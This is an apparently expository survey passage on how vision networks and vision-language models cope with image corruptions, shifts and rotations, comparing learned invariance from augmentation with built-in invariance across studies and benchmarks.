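Multimodal models, which combine a vision encoder with a language model, also handle some alterations much better than others. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families in March 2026. They applied 49 kinds of alteration, most at three strengths, to the images in two sets of multiple-choice questions. The table gives the average loss over nine models on MMBench, the set that depends more on the images.

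| Alteration | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Strong reduction in brightness | 1.6 |
| Conversion to greyscale | 3.2 |
| Left-right flip | 6.9 |
| Mild glass blur | 8.1 |
| Colour inversion | 10.1 |
| Upside-down flip | 10.3 |

Most mild corruptions lowered a model's score by no more than one point. Strong resampling and elastic distortion caused the largest drops, up to 34 points. Model size did not explain the differences between model families. On MMBench, fewer of the alterations caused severe failures in Qwen3-VL with 4 billion parameters than in InternVL3.5 with 14 billion.

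Saxena and colleagues suggest that rearranging small areas of an image disrupts the patches that vision transformers process, whereas noise and dim light leave the layout intact. Familiarity could also contribute, because dim and compressed photographs are common on the web, unlike elastic distortions. The researchers did not examine the training data, so they can't separate these explanations.

The losses from flips and colour inversion are harder to interpret. MMBench includes questions about positions and colours, and the researchers kept the original answers. If a question asks which object is on the left, flipping the image changes the correct answer, so a model that responds correctly to the new image counts as wrong. Some of the measured loss may therefore come from outdated answers rather than model errors. MMMU-Pro, the second set of questions, can instead understate the effect of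 corruption because the models make less use of its images. They lost only 4.2 points there when the images were upside down, but they lost only 11.9 points when they received no image at all, compared with 46.7 on MMBench.

A model's answers are a poor guide to the invariance of its encoder, as studies of rotation show. *RotBench* (2025) tested whether multimodal models could tell how far an image had been turned. They reliably recognised upright and upside-down images but had trouble with turns of 90 and 270 degrees. *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (2026) reported that a simple linear model could recover the angle from the encoders' representations to within about 3 degrees. The representations are therefore not invariant to rotation, even when the complete model can't name the angle. This agrees with the earlier finding that training on ordinary photographs does not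 make networks ignore orientation.

Newer models also remain vulnerable to strong versions of familiar corruptions. In November 2026, Kim and Moon's *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* tested 27 open models and six proprietary ones, including GPT-6.1 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model predicted its accuracy on degraded images before answering any questions. Under blur and occlusion, most open models predicted too large a loss, often a fall to zero accuracy, while their actual accuracy fell to about chance. GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 made much closer predictions, but the average loss of other models was still a slightly better guide than either model's own prediction.

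Video models share some of these weaknesses. *GRAPE-Bench* (2026) tested 23 open models on videos with 12 kinds of corruption. Glass occlusion caused the largest loss for all 23, and defocus caused the second largest for 22. Out-of-focus pictures are common on the web, so these models were probably trained on some. Training on a corruption evidently does not make a model immune to it, particularly when the corruption removes details the question depends on.

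## Learned and built-in invariance when the images change

A network can learn to ignore a one-pixel shift in one kind of picture and not in another, even though such a shift is about the smallest change that augmentation can train it to ignore. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, compared three ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10. The first trained without augmentation, the second on images shrunk by a random amount and placed at random positions on a black background, and the third on images enlarged by a random amount and then cropped at random. Both augmented networks trained on objects in many positions, so either could have learned to ignore position in general.

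Azulay and Weiss then shifted test images of various sizes by one pixel and recorded how often the predicted class changed. Augmentation made predictions more stable mainly on images prepared the same way as the network's training images. They found no evidence that either network had learned a general invariance to shifts.

### One-pixel shifts on ImageNet

The same researchers measured the size of the problem in standard ImageNet networks trained with random crops. In one test, they cut a random square from each of 1,000 photographs, resized it to 224 × 224 pixels, and moved the square by one pixel. In another, they shrank each photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it on a black background, and moved it by one pixel. The table gives the percentage of predictions that changed.

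| Network | Crop | Shrunken photograph on black |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 6.2 | 18 |
| ResNet-50 | 6.1 | 20 |
| DenseNet-121 | 6.8 | 19 |

A ResNet-50 from a different software library did worse on both tests, at 14% and 29%.

When the photograph on the black background was almost full size, predictions changed only about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% at 100 pixels in the more modern networks, so the background is not the main cause. Object size seems to matter more, because small objects are rare in ImageNet. Almost every picture of a Tibetan terrier, for example, is a centred close-up of the dog's face.

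Azulay and Weiss also tested this idea without shrinking any images. They scored how typical each photograph was by comparing its representation with those of the ten most similar training images. Predictions for the most typical photographs almost never changed after a one-pixel shift, while those for the least typical changed nearly 30% of the time, even though all the test images were crops like those used in training.

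Unusual photographs are harder to classify, and a network that gives two classes nearly equal probability can switch between them after any small disturbance. This probably explains only part of the result. The probability assigned to the top class changed much more for unusual photographs, which would not happen if the network were only switching between near-ties. A network's confidence also predicted its stability less well than the photograph's similarity to the training images did.

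### Why convolution does not guarantee invariance

Convolutional image networks such as ResNet-50 apply the same small filters at every position. If the object moves, the filter responses move with it, and averaging them over all positions should cancel the movement. But most of these networks also subsample, for example by keeping only every second response in each direction. The network may then keep a filter's strong response at one exact spot when the object is on an even column and discard it when the object is on an odd one. One of the networks in the study, InceptionResNetV2, subsamples by a factor of 60 in each direction, so its architecture guarantees exact invariance for only one shift in 3,600.

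Removing the subsampling restores the guarantee of shift invariance. Azulay and Weiss trained a small network without subsampling on CIFAR-10. It was about 80% accurate, like its ordinary counterpart, and perfectly invariant to shifts, even when images were shrunk to sizes absent from its training and placed on a black background. The extra computation makes this approach impractical for large images.

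Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, found a method that needs less computation. A network that keeps every second response in each direction could keep any of four grids of responses. An ordinary network always keeps the same grid, while theirs keeps the one with the strongest responses, so the choice of grid moves with the image.

They compared this network with others on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images and on the same images turned upside down. None of the networks had trained on upside-down images. Consistency is the percentage of images whose predicted class stays the same after a shift of up to three pixels. Pixels shifted off one edge re-enter at the opposite edge.

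| ResNet-18 version | Consistency, upright | Consistency, upside down | Accuracy, upright | Accuracy, upside down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shifted images | 97.8 | 84.9 | 94.2 | 45.0 |
| Blurring before subsampling | 98.2 | 89.2 | 94.3 | 46.2 |
| Built-in shift invariance | 100 | 100 | 94.0 | 44.8 |

The augmented network's predictions changed about seven times as often on upside-down images as on upright ones. The network with built-in invariance remained perfectly invariant, but this did not help it recognise the objects. All three networks misclassified more than half of the upside-down images. The comparison does not show how much of the benefit of augmentation was lost, because no ordinary network was tested on upside-down images.

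A later experiment includes that baseline and a much larger change of domain. Chaman and Dokmanić (2021), in *Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling*, trained networks to reconstruct MRI scans of knees and then tested them on ImageNet photographs. A reconstruction should shift with its input, so the relevant property is equivariance. They measured the error as the difference between the reconstruction of a shifted input and the shifted reconstruction of the original input.

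| Network | Error on knee scans (× 10⁻⁴) | Error on photographs (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 9.6 to 14 | 87 |
| Trained on shifted scans | 1.3 to 1.4 | 19 |
| Built-in equivariance | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The two figures for knee scans come from two types of scan. The augmented network's error rose about fourteenfold on photographs, so the learned property clearly weakened. But the ordinary network's error rose too. The augmented network's error was roughly a tenth of the ordinary network's on the scans and about a fifth on the photographs, so much of the relative benefit of augmentation survived the change from knees to everyday photographs.

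### Digits and clothing

Rotation gives a similar contrast between familiar and unfamiliar images. Lyle and colleagues trained small fully connected networks, which have no convolutions, on either MNIST digits or Fashion-MNIST, a set of small black-and-white pictures of clothing in the same format as the digits. Training included rotations by multiples of 90 degrees. Throughout training, they measured how much each network's output varied across the four orientations of test images from both datasets.

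As the digit network's output became more stable on rotated digits, it became less stable on rotated clothing. The results for unfamiliar images also varied much more between training runs, as one would expect if the training loss does not directly constrain them.

Invariance carried over better from clothing to digits than from digits to clothing. In *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, Lyle (2022) calls this difference somewhat surprising and suggests that it arises because clothing images are more varied than digits. A network trained on clothing may be able to interpolate between its training examples to handle digits, whereas one trained on digits has to extrapolate to clothing. This is a reasonable guess, but the experiment compared only two datasets, which also differ in other ways. For instance, clothing fills more of the frame, so it may produce larger outputs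 in a network trained on thin pen strokes.

The measured variance is not normalised, so some of the rise on clothing may only mean that the network had started to respond more strongly to images of all kinds.

Lyle also looked for invariance in the learning process instead of the outputs. The gradient for an image gives the change to the network's weights that would most quickly reduce the loss on that image. If a network treats four orientations of a picture as the same thing, their gradients should point in the same direction. Lyle compared batches of 32 unrelated CIFAR-10 images with batches of eight images in four orientations each. In networks that averaged their features over the orientations, the gradients for the four orientations of an image were aligned, as the design guarantees. The augmented network had learned to label rotated images correctly, but its gradients for four orientations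 of one image were about as independent as those for four different images.

### Three measures and an invariance penalty

Moskalev and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of learned and built-in invariance. They used three measures, each comparing an image x with a transformed version gx. Here f(x) stands for the network's logits.

- Logit error: the average of ½‖f(x) − f(gx)‖², half the squared distance between the two sets of logits.
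- Prediction error: the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two softmax outputs.
- Saliency similarity: the average cosine similarity between the saliency map of x and that of gx after turning it back to the original orientation. A value of 1 means that the network relied on the same parts of the image both times.

The comparison also included a third way to obtain invariance, an invariance penalty that compares the outputs for different versions of an image with one another. The training program minimises

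classification loss + ν × logit error

where ν sets the strength of the penalty. Moskalev and colleagues trained all their networks with augmentation and added the penalty to one group. Another group had invariance built into the first layer. The table gives results on test digits, averaged over four training runs, for quarter turns and for a set of three horizontal shifts.

| Transformation | Method | Accuracy (%) | Logit error | Saliency similarity |
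|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Built-in invariance | 94.6 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Rotation | Augmentation | 94.0 | 98.6 | 0.17 |
| Rotation | Augmentation with penalty | 87.9 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Shift | Built-in invariance | 96.6 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Shift | Augmentation | 96.2 | 50.8 | 0.57 |
| Shift | Augmentation with penalty | 93.1 | 0.01 | 0.95 |

A logit error of 98.6 corresponds to a typical distance of about 14 between the logits for two orientations of a digit. The predictions changed much less than this distance suggests, because a class whose logit is far above the others stays highest when the logits change. With the penalty, the distance was about 0.2, but accuracy fell by 6.1 percentage points for rotation and 3.1 for shifts.

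Moskalev and colleagues adjusted the strength of the penalty until saliency similarity reached at least 0.95, so the last column shows only that the adjustment worked. The loss of accuracy therefore comes from meeting a very strict target, and a weaker penalty might have reduced accuracy less. They also kept only pixels with at least 90% of the maximum importance, then blurred the map. If two strokes of a digit matter almost equally, a small change in their ranking can move the map from one to the other. The similarity of 0.17 may therefore exaggerate how differently the augmented network processed the orientations, although the large logit error and Lyle's gradients also suggest that it processed them differently.

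### Blending digits into clothing

Moskalev and colleagues next tested how well each kind of invariance survived a gradual change of domain. They mixed the two datasets according to

blended data = (1 − β) × digits + β × clothing

and increased β from 0, which leaves only digits, towards 1, which leaves only clothing. At each step they measured the prediction error and the share of the original accuracy that remained.

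The augmented network's invariance declined quickly, even when the images contained only a little clothing. The networks with built-in invariance or the penalty kept a low error when the images changed much more. The penalised network's stability is more surprising, because its training applied the penalty only to digits.

The results for accuracy were less clear. Built-in invariance preserved a larger share of the original accuracy than augmentation did. The penalty also preserved a larger share for shifts, but not for rotation, where the penalised network's accuracy did not match its stability. Moskalev and colleagues suggest that this was because the network was less accurate on ordinary digits, since networks that do better on familiar data tend to do better on unfamiliar data too. Accuracy also becomes harder to interpret as β rises, because an image that is mostly a shoe has no correct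 digit label.

### What the penalty does to a linear network

The penalised network may owe its stability to a loss of sensitivity. Moskalev and colleagues investigated this by working out what the penalty does in the simplest possible case, a linear network h(x) = Wx, where W is a matrix of weights. Take one image x and one transformation G, also written as a matrix, and let ε = x − Gx be the difference between the image and its transformed version. The logit error is then

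½‖Wx − WGx‖² = ½‖Wε‖²

Its gradient with respect to W is WΣ, where Σ = εεᵀ. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so with very small steps they follow

dW/dt = −WΣ

and the solution is

W(t) = W(0) exp(−Σt)

The matrix Σ has only one non-zero eigenvalue, ‖ε‖², with eigenvector ε. Multiplying by exp(−Σt) therefore shrinks the network's response to ε by the factor exp(−‖ε‖²t) and leaves its response to every perpendicular direction unchanged. As t grows, the response to the difference between x and Gx fades to zero, and the network then gives both the same output.

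The largest singular value of W is the greatest factor by which the network can magnify any input. Since exp(−Σt) never magnifies anything, this value can't grow:

σ_max(W(t)) ≤ σ_max(W(0))

Moskalev and colleagues call this effect spectral decay, but the largest singular value can stay the same under their result. Suppose an image has two pixels, (3, 1), the transformation swaps them, and the network starts with weights (2, 0), so that it returns 6 for the image and 2 for the swapped version. Here ε = (2, −2). Training on the penalty alone moves the weights to (1, 1), and the output becomes 4 for both. The largest singular value falls from 2 to about 1.41. The network is no longer sensitive to the swap, but it is as sensitive to overall brightness as before, since making both pixels one unit brighter still raises the output by 2. If the network had started with weights (1, 1), training would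 have changed neither the weights nor the largest singular value.

The proof shows that the penalty does not increase the largest singular value, but not that a network becomes less sensitive to changes unrelated to the transformation. It also leaves out the classification loss, which can make the weights grow, and considers only one image and one transformation. With many images, the differences between originals and rotated copies span many more directions, and an invariant linear network cannot respond to any of them. For quarter turns of a 36 × 36 image, the size used in the experiments, such a network can depend only on the sums of 324 groups of four pixels, instead of on 1,296 separate pixels. This restriction applies to any linear network with exact rotation invariance, whether the invariance comes from a penalty or from the design.

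### Measured loss of sensitivity

Measurements on the trained five-layer networks suggest a wider loss of sensitivity. Moskalev and colleagues calculated each network's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change in each pixel affects each output. Its largest singular value is the greatest effect a small change can have on the outputs, relative to the size of the change. This value was considerably smaller in the penalised networks than in those trained with augmentation alone, for both rotations and shifts.

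They repeated the test with three forms of the penalty, based on the prediction error, the logit error, and the logit error divided by the squared size of the logits. A network can reduce the ordinary logit error simply by making all its logits smaller, and the division prevents this. Sensitivity and accuracy fell with all three forms.

The researchers conclude that these networks become invariant to one transformation by responding less to any change in the input. The measurements support this, but the Jacobian's largest singular value describes only the direction in which the network is most sensitive, so a fall in it doesn't prove that sensitivity fell in every direction. The value also depends on the scale of the logits. Halving all the logits halves the Jacobian without changing how the network ranks the classes. A stronger test would compare the response to rotation with the response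 to changes that should alter the prediction.

### How reassuring is the stability?

The penalised network still classified 87.9% of the digits correctly, so it was clearly using its input. Smaller logits also cannot fully explain the digit results, because multiplying all the logits by the same number barely changes the cosine similarity between two saliency maps.

The evidence is weaker on clothing. Moskalev and colleagues reported how much the prediction changed when a garment was turned, but not how much it differed between a shirt and a shoe. If the network gave nearly the same output for both, its low error under rotation would be weak evidence that it had learned rotation invariance.

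The measure they used makes this possibility more serious. Suppose a two-class network gives an upright garment probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the same garment on its side 60% and 40%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is about 0.23. If all the logits are ten times smaller, the probabilities become roughly 55% and 45% upright, and 51% and 49% on its side. The divergence falls to 0.004, although rotation changes the logits by the same proportion as before. A less sensitive network can therefore look much more invariant on this measure without handling rotation any better.

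The penalised network's stability is thus only weak evidence that it had learned rotation invariance that is useful on clothing. The augmented network's failure is easier to interpret, because its predictions changed when the image was rotated, however one explains the penalised network's success.

### Larger networks and newer comparisons

In the small digit experiments, Moskalev and colleagues trained networks with about 230,000 parameters on 10,000 images. They leave open whether the findings apply to other architectures and training methods. Fully connected networks may be especially likely to learn separate features for each position or orientation, because they have no built-in way to share a filter between different parts of an image. Kvinge and colleagues tested a rotation-equivariant network on many more datasets. In some experiments with new objects, learned invariance did transfer.

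Among larger networks, the most direct comparison concerns shifts. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested DINOv2, OpenCLIP trained on two billion captioned images, and several networks trained on ImageNet. These included AFC, which has built-in invariance to cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the other. When a real camera turns slightly, by contrast, one strip of the scene disappears and a new strip appears. Shifman and Weiss imitated this by moving a 224-pixel crop within a 256-pixel photograph, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the object stayed fully visible.

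To test the representation, they searched 1,300 other pictures of the same class for the one most similar to each photograph, and checked whether shifting the photograph changed the match. The table gives the percentage of photographs for which no shift within the limit changed the outcome.

| Network | Same class, 1 pixel | Same nearest picture, 1 pixel | Same nearest picture, up to 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
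| ResNet-50 | 86.5 | 46.3 | 10.4 |
| OpenCLIP | 85.4 | 57.0 | 22.2 |
| DINOv2 | 93.5 | 62.4 | 26.9 |
| ConvNeXt, large | 94.4 | 65.6 | 29.1 |
| AFC (built-in) | 97.3 | 89.8 | 55.0 |

Models trained on web-scale data were not exactly invariant even to a one-pixel shift of an ordinary photograph. Their predicted classes were far more stable than their representations, much as in the digit networks. The search test is demanding, however, because a tiny change can alter which of two almost equally similar pictures ranks first.

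AFC was the most stable network but not perfectly stable, because its guarantee covers only cyclic shifts. It was less accurate than DINOv2 (74.9% against 84.1%), though the two differ in size and training data as well as design. All the photographs came from ImageNet, so the experiment does not measure how either kind of invariance changes on unfamiliar images.

Other comparisons give mixed results. *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?* (2025) summarises two of them. Quiroga and colleagues (2020) found no advantage for equivariant networks in image classification, whereas Gerken and colleagues (2022) found a clear advantage in labelling the regions of spherical images. Larger augmented networks and more data narrowed that gap but did not close it. Newer work also confirms that augmentation makes representations more invariant, but not fully invariant. In *SEIS* (2026),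 which scores each layer of a network, augmentation raised the deepest layer's invariance score from about 0.28 to 0.41.

### Adding invariance after training

An augmented network can also gain a guarantee of invariance at test time, without retraining. Shifman and Weiss did this for shifts with a fixed rule that scores every possible crop of the photograph and passes only the highest-scoring one to the network. After a small shift, the same crop usually still scores highest, so the network receives the same input. The choice can change only if the best crop lies near the edge of the allowed positions.

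For an image n pixels wide, a crop k pixels wide and shifts of up to Δ pixels, the share of images on which the output can't change is at least

((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))²

provided that the highest-scoring crop is equally likely to be anywhere. With n = 224, k = 140 and Δ = 1, the guarantee is 91%. In practice, the method raised DINOv2's stability on the nearest-picture test from 62.4% to 95.1% and lowered its accuracy from 84.1% to 82.4%. The guarantee does not depend on the network's training data, but the condition about crop positions could fail on unusual images, such as those with large blank areas.

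For rotations and other transformations with a small orbit, one can average the network's outputs over the whole orbit. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) tested this on small two-layer networks. Networks that used only augmentation during training did not reach the target performance on tasks that a network with built-in symmetry solved. When the augmented network also averaged its outputs over the orbit, its results were identical to those of the built-in design at every step of training, because a network that averages over the orbit in both training and testing is mathematically the same model as one with that averaging built in.

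## New objects, random patterns and new classes

The strongest evidence that learned invariance carries over comes from Transforms-2D, a synthetic image collection. Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi built it for *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* because ordinary datasets don't record how their images differ. CIFAR-10, for example, labels an image as a cat but doesn't record the cat's position or pose.

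Each class in Transforms-2D is built from a single photograph of an object, such as a banana or a sock, with the background removed. To make an image, a program randomly transforms the object and pastes it onto one of 867 nature scenes. Two images of the same class therefore differ only in the transformation and the background. The dataset has 61 objects and 18 types of transformation.

| Category | Transformations |
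|---|---|
| Geometric | shift, rotation, scaling, shear, vertical flip, horizontal flip |
| Photometric | hue, brightness, greyscale, reduced colour depth, inversion, sharpening |
| Corruption | blur, noise, pixelation, elastic distortion, erasing, contrast |

Speicher and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-18 for each transformation, using 50,000 small images of 30 objects, and trained others on unaltered objects for comparison. They measured how much each transformation changed the networks' representations. Their sensitivity score, a form of normalised invariance error, divides the average distance between two randomly altered versions of the same object on the same background by the average distance between any two test images. Lower scores mean more invariance.

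### How much invariance carries over

The team measured the score on the training objects, new objects, random patterns and CIFAR images. In the random-pattern set, each class is a fixed square of random pixels on a random background. The table compares networks trained with the transformation in question to networks trained on unaltered objects. The last column gives the difference between their scores as a share of the difference on the training objects.

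| Test images | Trained with the transformation | Trained without | Difference | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.25 | – |
| New objects | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 108% |
| Random patterns | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 40% |

The full advantage carried over to new objects, whereas the digit networks' rotation invariance declined quickly on clothing. However, the new objects appeared on the same kind of background as the old ones. On random patterns and CIFAR-10 images, less than half of the advantage remained. The loss looks larger in relative terms, since training with the transformation lowered the score by 64% on both familiar and new objects but by only 16% on random patterns and CIFAR-10.

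The standard deviation of the scores on CIFAR-10 was 0.21 for both groups of networks, three times the difference between their averages. On random patterns it was 0.16 for both. If these figures describe ten independent runs, each CIFAR-10 average has a standard error of about 0.07, as large as the difference. The ResNet-18 result on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence on its own.

Speicher and colleagues repeated the experiment with three more architectures. The networks trained with the transformation had the lower average score on every test set, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The next table gives the share of the original advantage that remained in each case. The percentages are rough because they come from rounded scores.

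| Architecture | New objects | Random patterns | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 108% | 44% | 28% |
| VGG-11 | 77% | 46% | 65% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74% | 30% | 35% |
| Vision transformer | 76% | 62% | 57% |

ResNet-18 was the only architecture that kept its whole advantage on new objects. The others kept about three quarters. On the more distant images, the share of the advantage kept ranged from 28% to 65%, so it is safer to conclude that transfer is partial than to give a single percentage.

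Training networks to be invariant to one transformation sometimes made them more invariant to another. Training on rotation or shear also increased invariance to flips, but training on flips did not increase invariance to either. Training on hue changes increased invariance to greyscale conversion, and vice versa.

### Training on random patterns

Speicher and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, training ResNet-18 networks on random patterns and testing them on photographs.

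| Test images | Trained with the transformation | Trained without | Difference | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar patterns | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.53 | – |
| New patterns | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 47% |
| Photographed objects | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 21% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 21% |

New random patterns were difficult even for networks trained on random patterns. This may be because two such patterns have no shapes in common, whereas photographs of different objects share features such as edges and smooth surfaces.

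Most of the apparent invariance on photographed objects did not come from learning the transformation, since networks trained without it scored 0.35 there, compared with 0.24 for networks trained with it. It may instead come from the backgrounds, which are the same in two altered versions of an object but usually differ between two images chosen at random. If a network trained on random pixels reacts strongly to differences between nature scenes, the average distance between test images grows and the score falls, even though the network is no more invariant.

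On CIFAR-10, networks trained on random patterns were almost as invariant to their training transformation as those trained on photographs (0.39 against 0.37). The networks evidently did not need realistic training images to learn to ignore a shift or a change of colour. Speicher and colleagues note that this can work only for transformations that the training images can represent. For example, a network can't learn to ignore an animal's pose from squares of random pixels.

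### Useful and harmful invariance

Invariance on new objects is valuable only if it helps with a task. To test whether it does, the team trained networks on one set of objects with three transformations, froze the representations, and fitted a new final layer to a task with altered objects. Networks trained with the same three transformations as the new task did much better than those trained with three others. This was true of all five architectures and of training sets from 1,000 to 500,000 images. Even the worst network trained with matching transformations did better than the best one trained with different transformations.

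The pattern was similar but weaker on real photographs. Networks were trained on half of the classes in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and their representations were tested on the other half. Matching transformations usually improved accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with the wrong transformations needed roughly 20 times as many images to reach the same accuracy. Retraining the whole network on the new task, instead of only the final layer, also reduced the disadvantage, especially with many new images.

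In another test, networks trained on more transformations than the new task required still reached almost 100% accuracy, while networks trained without some of the required transformations did worse. Extra invariance was therefore harmless as long as the new task did not depend on a property the network had learned to ignore.

Learned invariance can greatly reduce accuracy when a new task depends on what the network learned to ignore. Speicher and colleagues pasted small objects at random onto CIFAR-10 images and trained a network to name the CIFAR class, which did not depend on the objects. They then froze its representation and fitted a new final layer to identify the objects. Accuracy was 15%, barely above the 10% expected by chance. A network trained on CIFAR-10 images without the objects reached 56% on the same task. Swapping one pasted object for another also changed the second network's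 representation more, with a sensitivity of 0.21 compared with 0.08 for the first.

### From large classes to small ones

In Transforms-2D, every training class appears in the full range of alterations. Real datasets are less even, and one may contain thousands of pictures of one animal in all kinds of light but only five of another, all taken at noon. A network could in principle learn to ignore lighting from pictures of the common animal, then also ignore it when classifying the rare one.

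Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, found that networks transfer invariances poorly between classes. They used Kuzushiji-49, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes, and removed images so that class sizes ranged from 4,828 images down to five. They made three versions of the dataset, one varying rotation, one background brightness and one stroke thickness. Each image received one random alteration that stayed the same throughout training. Ordinary augmentation would have shown the network many versions of every image, including those in the smallest classes, and so hidden any failure to transfer.

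Zhou and colleagues measured invariance by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the softmax outputs for a test image and a randomly altered version of it. They calculated this separately for each class and repeated the experiment with 30 different assignments of characters to class sizes. For all three alterations, the divergence rose as the classes got smaller. Networks had learned to ignore rotation for common characters but much less so for rare ones. Low confidence on rare characters would have hidden this pattern rather than caused it, because the divergence tends to be low when a network is unsure of its answers.

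The small classes had fewer original characters as well as fewer rotations, and either could have explained their lower invariance. To separate the two, the researchers built datasets in which every class started from five characters, then enlarged some classes by adding more altered copies of those five. The larger classes again showed more invariance, so the variety of alterations mattered even when classes had the same number of original characters. However, larger classes also appear more often in ordinary training, which may have contributed.

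Sampling all classes equally often late in training, a common remedy for class imbalance, increased invariance somewhat, but the gap between large and small classes remained. Repeating five rotated characters trains the network on them more often but adds no new angles.

### Learning the alterations from the data

If the alteration is known, it can be applied to every class as augmentation. Zhou and colleagues developed generative invariance transfer for alterations that are unknown or hard to program, such as a change of scenery. They trained an image generator to produce plausible variations of a picture without using the picture's class as an input. The generator learns mostly from the large classes, but it can apply the variations it learns there to the small ones. A classifier then trains on a mixture of real and generated images.

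The method made invariance more even across the character classes, with the largest improvements in the smallest classes. The table gives accuracy in percent, weighting every class equally. All the networks also used equal sampling of the classes late in training.

| Dataset | No generated images | Generated variations | True alteration as augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, background brightness | 42.2 | 50.0 | 44.2 |
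| Characters, stroke thickness | 39.5 | 49.2 | 53.6 |
| German traffic signs | 64.5 | 75.2 | – |
| CIFAR-10, unequal classes | 74.3 | 77.3 | – |
| CIFAR-100, unequal classes | 41.0 | 42.7 | – |
| TinyImageNet, unequal classes | 17.0 | 17.4 | – |

In the first row, generated variations did better than the true alteration. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the generator had also learned natural differences in handwriting. The gain in accuracy therefore isn't a pure measure of how much invariance to brightness transferred.

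The quality of the generated images limited the method. Training on them could reduce invariance and accuracy on large classes, which already had enough real variation, so the team usually generated images only for classes below a certain size. Without that restriction, accuracy on traffic signs was 66.2% instead of 75.2%. The researchers did not try to generate rotations because they knew of no generator of this type that had learned them. The method also brought no improvement on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of 8,142 species. On CIFAR-100, RandAugment's standard alterations gave higher accuracy (45.5%) than the generated variations, so the generator was not the best choice when suitable alterations were already available.

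These results seem to conflict with the nearly complete transfer to new objects in Transforms-2D. One likely reason is that more classes showed the full variation there. All 30 training objects did, whereas the three largest character classes held about 84% of the images in the unequal dataset. A network can handle rotation in three characters by learning what each looks like at every angle, but this doesn't help with the other 46. The studies also used different measures, with Speicher and colleagues using representations and Zhou and colleagues using class probabilities.

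*Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations* (2021) supports this explanation. In its experiments, networks were trained on one group of objects in all orientations and on a second group in only a few. As the training data became more diverse, the networks got better at recognising the second group in new orientations, mainly those equivalent to rotating the image. Networks with more invariant representations of the first group also tended to have more invariant representations of the second.

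*When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (2020) proposes a mechanism for this generalization in individual neurons. If a neuron responds strongly to one car model, and about equally from every familiar angle, it should respond similarly from an angle at which that car never appeared in training.

### A missing pose

A network may fail to recognize a class at an angle missing from that class's training images, even when the other classes appear at every angle. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, trained three types of network on MNIST digits rotated to eight evenly spaced angles. They included every combination of digit and angle except one digit upright, such as the 5. The networks were accurate on ordinary test images but considerably less accurate on upright 5s. Training for more than 1,000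 passes through the data did not help, but using more angles did, and with enough angles the networks classified the missing pose correctly.

Perin and Deny explain this with the theory of very wide networks. In the limit of infinite width, and with suitably scaled weights, training becomes equivalent to kernel regression. A kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are, and kernel regression predicts the label of a new input by combining the training labels according to these similarities. The network's architecture fixes the kernel before training begins, so training can't make an upright 5 and a sideways 5 more similar.

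Their simplest example replaces the digits with points on two parallel circles, one above the other. Points on the first circle are labelled +1 and points on the second are labelled −1. Each circle has N evenly spaced points, which represent the rotations of one image. The second circle is turned slightly so that, seen from above, its points lie midway between those of the first. The task is to predict the label of one removed point from the rest.

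If the points are listed in order around the circles, the labels alternate between +1 and −1. The similarity between two points depends only on how many places apart they are in the list. One can therefore describe the kernel by its strength λ at each frequency, from patterns that are constant around the circle to those that alternate at every step. The difference between the true label and the prediction is

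error = (1/λ_N) / (average of 1/λ over all frequencies)

where λ_N is the strength of the alternating pattern, the same pattern as the labels. An error below 1 gives a prediction with the correct sign.

In a numerical example, the circles have a radius of 1 and are 0.53 apart. Similarity falls with distance along a bell curve, from 1 for identical points to 0.2 for opposite points on the same circle. The correct answer is +1.

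| Points on each circle | Distance between circles | Prediction for the missing point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | −0.82 |
| 4 | 0.53 | −0.2 |
| 8 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1.93 | 0.05 |

With two points on each circle, the nearest neighbours of the missing point belong to the wrong class, so the prediction is wrong. With eight, the missing point has close neighbours on its own circle, so the prediction is nearly perfect. Moving the circles apart also helps, because the points from the wrong class become less similar to the missing one.

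Success therefore requires that the classes be far enough apart and each orbit dense enough, as measured by the kernel. Perin and Deny describe this as local structure prevailing over the structure that comes from the symmetry. The network interpolates between neighbouring angles, and it does not learn from the other classes that rotation is irrelevant. This also explains why accuracy on the missing digits rose gradually with the number of angles, without a sudden jump that would suggest the network had learned that rule.

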